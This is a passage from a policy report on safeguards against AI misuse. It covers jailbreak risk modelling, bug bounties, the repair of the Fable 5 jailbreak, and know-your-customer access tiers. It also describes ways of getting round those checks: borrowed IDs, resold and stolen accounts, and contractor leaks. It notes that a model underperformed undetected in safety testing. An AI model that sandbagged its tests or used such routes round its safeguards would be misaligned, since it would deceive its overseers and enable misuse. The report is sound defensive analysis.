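Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let there be ten attempts a year, and let an attacker need 100 answers, after which the attempt has a 10% chance of success. An unprotected assistant supplies five answers a day, so the work takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 60. Without any assistant, the attacker needs 120 days. Half of all attackers persist for 20 days, 10% for 60 days and 2% for 120. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then:

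- no assistant: 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02
- unprotected assistant: 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- protected assistant: 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.48 to 0.08, removing five-sixths of the added risk, even though they don't stop anyone willing to spend 60 days.

Because a new jailbreak can suddenly shrink *E*(*r*), the safety case includes rules for the period after release. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming it for as long as it is available, and corrects the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making all safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time for the rest of their project,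 so a month would have been enough time to respond.

The model rests on six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Some assumptions are harder to make cautious than others.

Attackers' persistence is probably the weakest input. Experts have to guess it, and red-teaming can't correct their guess. The result also depends heavily on it. If the share of attackers in the example who persist for 60 days is 30% instead of 10%, the number of successful attacks with the protected assistant triples to 0.3 a year.

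The model also assumes that attempts are independent, although one shared jailbreak helps every attacker at once. Continuous testing and searches of online forums and black markets are meant to catch shared jailbreaks, but they can't catch a method that its discoverer keeps private. It also isn't enough for each tester to be more competent than the average novice, because a novice can use a method found by someone far more skilled than the testers.

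A further assumption is that attackers send the protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they send the unprotected one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, object that evaluations built on openly harmful requests miss attackers who split up their task. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers send any input that produces the forbidden information, so testers could split up their tasks too, but they will do so only if they have the patience and incentive to try it.

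Some of the supporting evidence has also weakened. In 2025 it was reasonable to argue that models couldn't cause large-scale harm on their own or fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing. The break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected have since undermined both arguments.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits slow routes to harm that need many requests. It fits a novice who faces months of laboratory work much better than a hacker who needs one good exploit and can use it immediately. They call the method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It still improves on reporting red-team hours alone, because readers can identify the specific numbers they disagree with.

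### Bounties and repairs after release

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a fault instead of using or publishing it. It extends red-teaming beyond launch and reaches people the developer would not have thought to invite. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the bounty also serves as a warning system, because risk is rising if reports start to take less effort to produce. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls within a novice's budget and retrains its filters on new attacks every 24 hours.

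OpenAI automates much of the search. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single processor) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it committed to continuing for as long as the models were in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, repairs the safeguards and tests again. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old faults had not returned. Replays test only known attacks, though, and attackers will usually try variations.

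The repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case producing code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of this and issued a directive on 12 June, three days after launch, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

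The repair took 18 days, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, although the model was offline throughout, so nobody could exploit the fault. The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during routine coding and debugging. If every repair does this, a filter will become steadily more annoying unless the developer keeps loosening it.

Anthropic argued that the finding had never justified a recall. Its tests showed that weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was.

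In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A reviewer can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives no advantage over existing tools scores CJS-0 whatever its other properties. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have scored highly, but it would score CJS-0 today because existing tools can find the flaw.

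Measuring against existing tools makes sense, but it also suits the company that proposed it. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon finding would presumably be rated CJS-0. If each developer can cite what its rivals' models already do, every release, careless or not, raises the baseline.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Such programmes borrow from software security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before the details become public. UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this practice applies to jailbreaks. A software flaw usually has a definite fix, but a classifier that learns to recognise one family of attacks better remains open to others.

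### Is delay enough?

Critics of filters have strong evidence. UK AISI broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025, automated attacks have since improved, and one published jailbreak can invalidate thousands of hours of clean testing. An attacker with a single project only needs a jailbreak that works on the few questions that matter to them, not a universal one.

Defenders mostly accept these facts. When it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to make narrow jailbreaks the only ones that take little effort, to make universal ones very difficult, and to catch the people who use them. UK AISI calls the benefit an "adaptation buffer". The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a dangerous ability will eventually reach people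 through systems with poor safeguards or none. Strong filters on the leading systems give vaccine makers, software companies and governments time to prepare before then.

The disagreement is therefore more about attackers than filters, and the answer probably differs by field. Six hours of expert work is no obstacle to a criminal group that expects to earn millions from an intrusion. A lone novice in biology has to find or buy a jailbreak, keep it working through weeks of questions, avoid bans and then succeed in the lab, so delay and detection have many more chances to work.

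Developers already hold some of the evidence that could settle the matter. Account records could show how many people return after a ban for seeking weapons information, and how long they keep trying. If most leave after one or two refusals, even a filter that experts can break in a day prevents a good deal of harm. If a substantial minority keep trying for weeks, Clymer and colleagues' model would give a much higher risk for the same red-team result. It would also help if developers published how long it takes to fix a jailbreak after its first use, particularly for jailbreaks that no one reported.

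Experiments could provide the remaining evidence. Most red-teamers are experts who don't risk a real ban, so a developer could recruit novices, enforce bans and see how far they get. It could also give one group a jailbroken model and another only the internet, then compare their work on a harmless task about as difficult as the harmful one. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes preliminary results from a trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would matter less if the jailbroken model gave people little advantage. If the advantage were large, it would be important to track how many hours it takes to find such a jailbreak and how many days it takes to fix it.

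## How do know-your-customer checks and tiered access work?

A content filter screens only the conversation, while a know-your-customer (KYC) check adds outside evidence about the user. Banks have run such checks for decades, and AI developers have borrowed the name and much of the procedure.

### From bank customers to AI users

Banks carry out KYC checks under anti-money-laundering laws. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes applying the method to AI tools for biology and stresses that identity checks and monitoring depend on each other. A bank needs monitoring to catch customers who turn to crime after their identity has been checked, but it can only trace suspicious transfers to a person if it knows who its customers are.

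A bank first verifies the customer's identity and refuses anyone on a government sanctions list. An AI developer can ask for a passport and a selfie, or for a company's legal name and registration number. This information shows that the customer exists, but not what they intend to do with the AI system.

The bank then judges how risky the customer is. A salaried employee's current account needs less attention than a company that moves money between several countries. For AI access, the comparable facts are the person's employer, role and declared purpose. Unlike an accountant, a penetration tester has an ordinary reason to ask for a working exploit, because companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses.

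Riskier customers get more thorough checks, which banks call enhanced due diligence. A bank might ask where a customer's money came from, and an AI developer might ask for professional certificates, client references or proof of past work. Tiered access builds on these checks by letting the developer require more evidence before it unlocks more dangerous capabilities.

Monitoring starts once the account is open. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some launderers split a large sum into smaller deposits, and the bank can see the pattern only by looking at several deposits together. An AI developer faces the same problem when an attacker divides a project into harmless-looking questions. A declared purpose helps because the developer can compare it with how the customer uses the account.

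A bank that suspects a crime reports it to the authorities and may close the account. AI developers can also revoke access, but the published rules of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes describe no similar reporting, so a user expelled by one company could apply to another. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of expelled users and institutions, modelled on how financial institutions already exchange information about suspicious customers.

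Account security matters more for AI than the banking comparison suggests. People usually notice money missing from their bank account and complain, but they may not notice that someone has stolen their AI account. If that account has loosened filters, the thief gets abilities that the developer meant to withhold.

The comparison with banking also has limits, because a developer can't take back an answer the way a bank can sometimes freeze money before it disappears. Laundering usually takes many transactions, which gives the bank time to spot it, whereas an attacker may need only one working exploit. Checks before access therefore matter more in cybersecurity than in banking.

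### An earlier proposal for computing providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on the customers of cloud companies, which rent out the computers for training AI models. The US government would make these companies verify any customer who wanted a large amount of computing power for advanced AI. It could then require them to report high-risk customers and to refuse some altogether.

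Egan and Heim's scheme would have been closer to banking than today's access programmes are, because the state would have received the reports. But it was aimed at organisations training their own powerful models. Someone who misuses a finished chatbot does not rent large amounts of computing power, so the checks would not identify them. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the scheme would miss some models that malicious actors build or use, and left those to other safeguards.

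Checks on users came later. In April 2025, IT Brew (2025) reported on OpenAI's new identity check for organisations that use its API. An analyst quoted in the article called it simpler than Microsoft's system and noted that it verified the organisation rather than each user. OpenAI says the current version can involve a physical government ID, a selfie, business documents and a comparison with official registration or tax records. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for a banned user to return under a new company name.

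### Why a verified user can have a looser filter

Verifying a user changes the probability that the person asking means harm, but it doesn't make a dangerous answer any less dangerous. The share of harmful requests can differ between groups of customers, just as it differs greatly between a benchmark and real traffic.

Let *q* be the share of harmful requests among all requests of one kind from one group of users. Let *L* stand for the evidence in the wording, meaning how many times more common such wording is in harmful requests than in harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are

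*q* / (1 − *q*) × *L*.

If the developer considers answering one harmful request as bad as refusing *C* honest ones, it should block a request whenever the odds that the request is harmful exceed 1/*C*.

As an invented example, consider requests for help turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and let *C* be 200. The filter should then block a request if the odds that it comes from an attacker are above 0.5%. Suppose one in 50 such requests from unknown accounts comes from an attacker, but only one in 5,000 from verified security staff does. With neutral wording (*L* = 1), the odds are about 2% for the unknown account and 0.02% for the verified one, so the filter should block the first request and answer the second.

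Now suppose the user adds that the owner of the target system must not find out, a condition 50 times more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones. The odds that the request is harmful rise to about even for the unknown account and to 1% for the verified one, so the filter should block both. This is why a sensible verified tier has a looser filter rather than no filter.

The calculation also shows why some help should be refused to every user. If the harm is so grave that *C* is 10,000, the limit falls to 0.01%, and even the verified user's neutral request is above it. A developer that takes mass-casualty weapons seriously will set *C* far higher than 10,000 for them.

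Verification also makes users accountable, because the developer can connect misuse to a real person or company, end their access permanently and help an investigation. This should deter some attackers from applying and some verified users from misusing the system, and both effects lower *q*. But determined attackers have the strongest reason to seek a looser filter, so the developer has to estimate *q* from what verified users do.

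### OpenAI's cyber and biology programmes

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, sorting vulnerability reports and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Users without access to either level can still use a model to review and patch their code under the standard safeguards.

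The levels cover different models. By the end of November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. Red users also got fewer refusals from the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and had access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model that other users can't reach. Customers need further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and must send their requests from internet addresses they have registered.

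OpenAI takes a user's employer into account when it grants access to GPT-6 Astra. A Blue user normally gets the model with standard safeguards, but one whose organisation has Red approval can get it with fewer refusals. The better-vetted organisation in effect vouches for its staff. OpenAI doesn't extend this to GPT-6.2 Astra, for which the user must also have Red approval.

Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The same article, from July 2026, reported that individual members would also need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. OpenAI now gives 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

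A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key that proves the user's identity without leaving the device during login, so a fake login page can't steal it. Many passkeys can still be copied between a person's phone and computer. OpenAI therefore requires at least one that stays on a physical security key, and checks signed information from the security key about its model. A thief in another country would have to get hold of that security key. The rule can't stop a member who lends it out or types in somebody else's questions.

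Members who switch off the stronger account security lose their approval and have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the security settings or overturn a failed verification. OpenAI once found a technical problem in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised and invited them to reapply.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, it is off by default, so the user must also turn it on. An approved engineer who asks an ordinary question therefore still gets the ordinary filters. This limits the looser setting to work that needs it, and should also make a hijacked account or a poorly supervised AI agent slightly less dangerous.

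OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into a product for outsiders. Otherwise a single verified company could pass on requests from thousands of unchecked people. Members must also follow a policy against cyber abuse, which prohibits acting on someone else's system without permission or beyond the permission given. The model can't verify that permission, so OpenAI relies on the member's word and on what it can find out afterwards.

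Under OpenAI's terms for trusted access, a business must cover the costs if a third party makes a claim over rule-breaking use of its credentials, and the usual limits on the business's liability don't apply. If an employee used the credentials to attack a hospital and the hospital sued OpenAI, the employer could have to pay. This gives a solvent company good reason to supervise its staff, but it doesn't deter a front company with no assets. Government bodies that can't legally accept the clause are exempt, and governments sign extra terms.

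OpenAI itself does not expect the identity and purpose checks to prevent all misuse, and it combines them with its other cyber safeguards.

OpenAI's biology programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is not open to private individuals. The difference makes sense because plenty of good security research comes from people working alone on a laptop, while serious work with pathogens needs a laboratory, which normally belongs to an institution.

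### Anthropic's three tiers and the two versions of one model

Anthropic started with a much smaller group of users. Earlier in 2026, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports two of the company's reasons: defenders needed a head start because models with similar cyber abilities could become more common within six to 12 months, and nobody in the industry yet had robust safeguards against misuse.

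Others who did security work could apply to the free Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic said at the time covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the version that replaced it on 6 October 2026, which has three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1. Only the cyber settings differ for customers admitted to the programme, and how much they differ depends on the tier. Anthropic's biology safeguards apply in every tier, because proof that someone is a penetration tester doesn't show that they should get help with pathogens.

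Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, so a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could be using Mythos within a week. Months earlier, its predecessor was reserved for chosen organisations. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to widen access once it had stronger protections. If its forecast about other models was right, restricting access to a small group would also achieve less each month.

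Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks, and only organisations can apply. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published software flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year and must show two certified testers and recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

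Applicants for this tier also vouch for their own security, including background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Self-declaration is weaker than inspection, but Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules. For example, it shuts off access for every workspace if an organisation using the API exceeds 75 approved users.

The top tier, Specialized Access, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer networks. It allows 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic and the US government review every application together. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its security staff defend the grid and never need to attack it.

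Anthropic bans some uses in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Organisations with an exemption for its strongest models can opt out of retention for internal work.

A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. It may do so if its own staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never sees the raw output. OpenAI has a similar rule, but Anthropic explains in more detail how a firm can get permission.

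### Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google has tied the release of a whole model, Gemini 4 Argon, to its access programme. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the model goes first to trusted cyber defenders in that programme, called the Fairwind Program. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan come next, while Google continues to adjust the filters using feedback from the first testers.

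The defenders and Google's own teams get a version without cyber guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic only loosen theirs, even at the highest access tier, so Google depends more on choosing the right customers.

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), the post that launched Fairwind in September, says Google wants to first reach governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others rely on. The post reports more than 650 partners. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly ask whether an applicant is legitimate, whereas Google also asks how much society would gain from protecting the applicant.

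Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams. They must use phishing-resistant logins, monitor how employees use the model, and not share or resell it. The permitted dual-use tasks include authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research.

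The programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies, governments | Identity and intended use; a hardware key for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models | Usually, fewer refusals on Astra; any unauthorised activity |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the newest models; GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber without further approval; use by outsiders |
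| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | The institution and its intended use | Some dual-use biology | The most dangerous categories |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; type of security work | Mythos for defensive work | Developing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of testing work and stricter security | Authorised attacks and exploit development | The highest-severity techniques |
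| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Uses banned in every tier, such as extortion |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, critical infrastructure, major technology platforms | Security history and ethical record | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber; for some, Argon without cyber guardrails | Work outside defence and research; resale |

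### "Know Your Scientist": universities as guarantors

Feldman and colleagues want to apply KYC to biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems that propose new proteins or predict their shapes. These tools usually output a molecular sequence or structure rather than an explanation in words. The proposal appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and in a journal that April. Its three tiers are layers of checking that apply to every user, unlike Anthropic's tiers, which are levels of access.

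The first layer is the research institution. A scientist applies through their university, company or hospital, which confirms who they are, assesses the project and vouches for them. An independent researcher needs an institution to sponsor them. The host, the organisation that runs the tool, keeps a list of institutions it trusts. The list can be long for a small protein model and very short for one that designs whole genomes. The host also refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for biological weapons offences.

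In the second layer, software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match, a reviewer compares the result with the declared purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a scientist working on an influenza vaccine, whose designs will resemble viral proteins. The reviewer would let that work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer investigation.

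The third layer checks for patterns over time, such as repeated matches or use inconsistent with the stated research. A human decides whether to suspend access.

The institution serves as a guarantor because, if it repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool, the host can cut off everyone there. This arrangement is modelled on the US system for controlling dangerous pathogens, in which laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and manage access themselves.

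Feldman and colleagues' proposal differs from the pathogen system, in which the Justice Department also assesses the individuals. It leaves federal vetting of individuals as an option for the riskiest tools, so the basic version relies much more on the institution's judgement. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government for Specialized Access more closely resemble the pathogen rules.

The threat of collective punishment could also backfire. A university that discovers misuse by one of its scientists would have a reason to keep quiet if reporting it might lead to hundreds of colleagues losing access. A host may also hesitate to expel a university that is a large customer. Feldman and colleagues recognise that competition could make a host reluctant to revoke access, which is one reason they want the shared list. A better rule might punish failures to check or report, but spare an institution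 that comes forward promptly.

### Do content filters suit biology as badly as Feldman and colleagues claim?

They argue that users can get around keyword filters by choosing other words, and that comparing a sequence with known pathogens misses designs that do the same damage with unfamiliar sequences. Software also can't yet predict reliably from a sequence alone whether a protein will be toxic or help a pathogen cause disease. They conclude that a host relying on filters must either obstruct much honest research or let dangerous designs through, so it should ask whether it trusts the user.

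The first three points are reasonable for design tools but apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot filter reads sentences, and users who want a weapon sometimes state that aim. Qwen3Guard caught every such request in BELLS-O, but those requests are easy to detect. Troubleshooting questions that a vaccine group might also ask are about as hard for a text filter to judge as sequences are for a sequence filter, so the argument also holds for chatbots in those cases.

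The last step is weaker. The host needs some reason to think that judgements about people are more reliable than the judgements about outputs they would replace, and Feldman and colleagues report no trial or error rate for institutional vetting. Universities check whether scientists are qualified and work safely, which is different from checking whether they secretly want to cause harm. Feldman and colleagues concede that a malicious insider would be hard to catch and that a state could set up a front institution.

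Vetting can still be worthwhile even if it detects no bad intentions. If fewer attackers have an institution willing to sponsor them, and those who do are easier to trace, then *q* falls. This is a good reason to use KYC alongside filters, but not to replace filters with it.

Two of the proposal's three layers depend on reading the outputs. If a new design resembles no known pathogen, the second layer won't flag it, whether the user is the vaccine scientist or the impostor. The third layer is partly limited in the same way, because repeated matches are among its warning signs. For the novel threats that worry Feldman and colleagues most, their framework therefore relies on the institution vouching for the user and on anything unusual in the user's behaviour.

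Feldman and colleagues seem to have changed their view of user verification. The preprint describes a shift "from content inspection to user verification", while the journal version describes verification as a supplement to content inspection. They add that judging whether an output fits the declared purpose takes considerable expertise, and that small companies without oversight committees may need a partner institution or a paid vetting service.

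Others who work on biological risk favour using the two kinds of check together. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, examine companies that make DNA to order, where customer verification and the screening of ordered sequences are already used together. They call the two checks complementary and want EU law to require both, because voluntary rules leave gaps, particularly for smaller suppliers and for desktop machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also argue for several layers, since the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to materials as well as on the AI.

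Feldman and colleagues also overstate how new their plan is when they write that earlier KYC proposals for biological AI amounted to single-sentence recommendations. A month before their preprint, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It covers risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them.

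All these plans require someone to control access to the tool. Feldman and colleagues say their framework doesn't work for open-source tools, which anyone can run at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools were both. Another study cited in the report found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Some hosts do restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use its protein design system, AlphaProteo. But the claim that institutions could adopt the framework immediately is true only for tools that still have a host, and the framework comes too late for the dangerous tools already in circulation.

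## Do access restrictions prevent misuse, and what do they cost?

An identity check that works as designed can still admit the wrong person, because whoever passes it may give the account to someone else. Most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve Anthropic. This may be due more to its strict regional limits and willingness to publish failures than to weak checks.

### Borrowed, resold and stolen accounts

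Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, and demand there supports a large trade in accounts. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes how every new barrier, from foreign credit cards to live face checks, has created a business selling ways around it. The face checks began in April 2026, when Anthropic started asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

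By November, brokers were paying people in Indonesia to open Claude accounts and pass the identity checks for strangers in China. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a student who earned just over a dollar for each recruit who completed a job. Sellers charged 65 yuan (about $10) or more for a verification. Better forgery detection doesn't help when the ID and the face both belong to a real, willing person. Anthropic does use other evidence, and one seller warned that the company might ban an account immediately after it passed. A Chinese entrepreneur estimated that he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans, and for a while he bought a replacement each time.

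Verifying 20 replacement accounts at $10 each would cost $200, less than 1% of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice attacker. But these would be ordinary accounts with the usual filters. Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access admit only organisations and ask for evidence of security work, so a borrowed passport would not be enough to get in. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access look more vulnerable to a borrowed passport because individuals can join and a photo ID is a large part of the evidence.

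Many Chinese users pay a "transfer station" instead of opening their own account. This is an overseas server that forwards requests from many people through a pool of accounts. Anthropic sees the server's address and the account holder's details, but not who is making the request. According to Qian, suppliers can replace a banned setup within hours. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, audited 17 such services and found that many secretly substituted weaker models. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while the real one scored 84%.

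Developers can catch this kind of trade when the volume is large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic identified the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other technical traces. By then they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. An attacker who asked only a few hundred questions would leave a much fainter pattern, although the questions themselves would be more likely to trigger a filter. Anthropic also said its security research programmes were among the sign-up routes fraudsters exploited most, and that it had tightened them.

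Stolen accounts can get thieves past identity checks because the owners have already been verified. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant have warned of thieves running up more than $100,000 in charges in one day at some companies. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, describes underground sellers who offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%. Some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

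An API key, the string of characters that software sends with each request, normally works for whoever holds it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole companies' API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A very large bill alerts the key's owner, but a careful thief can keep usage low enough to avoid one. A hardware passkey protects a person's login but not a stolen API key. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to use registered internet addresses, which deals with this weakness more directly.

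### Front companies, contractors and insiders

Resellers have also set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. The article relays a Korean newspaper's report, which drew partly on The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, so the details are third-hand. Checking official records will not expose a shell company, because its registration number is genuine. Anthropic requires small testing firms to be at least a year old and show client work, which should stop a new company but may not stop a fraudster who buys an old one.

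The most serious known failure involved people who already had valid credentials. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyber attacks. The next day Anthropic confirmed it was investigating. It told reporters it had found no breach beyond the contractor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

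A risk report that Anthropic published in August describes what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but it learned from an outside tip rather than detecting the intrusion itself.

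A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had admitted probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If 5,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

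The same August report disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often too weakly to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so no reviewer saw them.

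When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old transcripts. Claude flagged 1,197 as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search would have caught any attacker, finding none among 50,000 people puts the share of attackers below about 0.006% (3/50,000), with 95% confidence. This gives some reassurance about people hired to do other work, but it is weak evidence about people who apply because they want a looser filter. The contractors also may not have known that the filters were off.

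### What developers have measured

Anthropic's best evidence for its restrictions comes from its own investigations. Between December 2025 and August 2026, it found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation. The criminals and spies it caught had used its less restricted models. This is consistent with the restrictions and filters working, but few attackers could have tried Mythos, and Fable only became public in June. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects.

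Attackers still did a lot of damage with the weaker models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole mail from government bodies and drone suppliers. Restricting the strongest model can limit what attackers gain from it, but doesn't prevent the harm that other models already make easier.

Measuring a vetting process directly requires knowing what share of impostors it approves and what share of honest applicants it rejects. OpenAI and Anthropic describe in detail what they ask for, but their descriptions don't include how often the decisions are wrong. Anthropic's count of 24,000 fraudulent accounts doesn't give either share, because nobody knows how many others escaped detection.

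*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety plans and found a similar lack of evidence. One plan, which refers to NVIDIA's NeMo software, includes identity screening for heavy users, limits on requests and strict isolation of the weights. The plan scored 0% for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

### Evidence from anti-money-laundering rules

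Bank-style checks have a longer record, and it isn't encouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers, some obviously suspicious, and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for others. International standards require such firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents.

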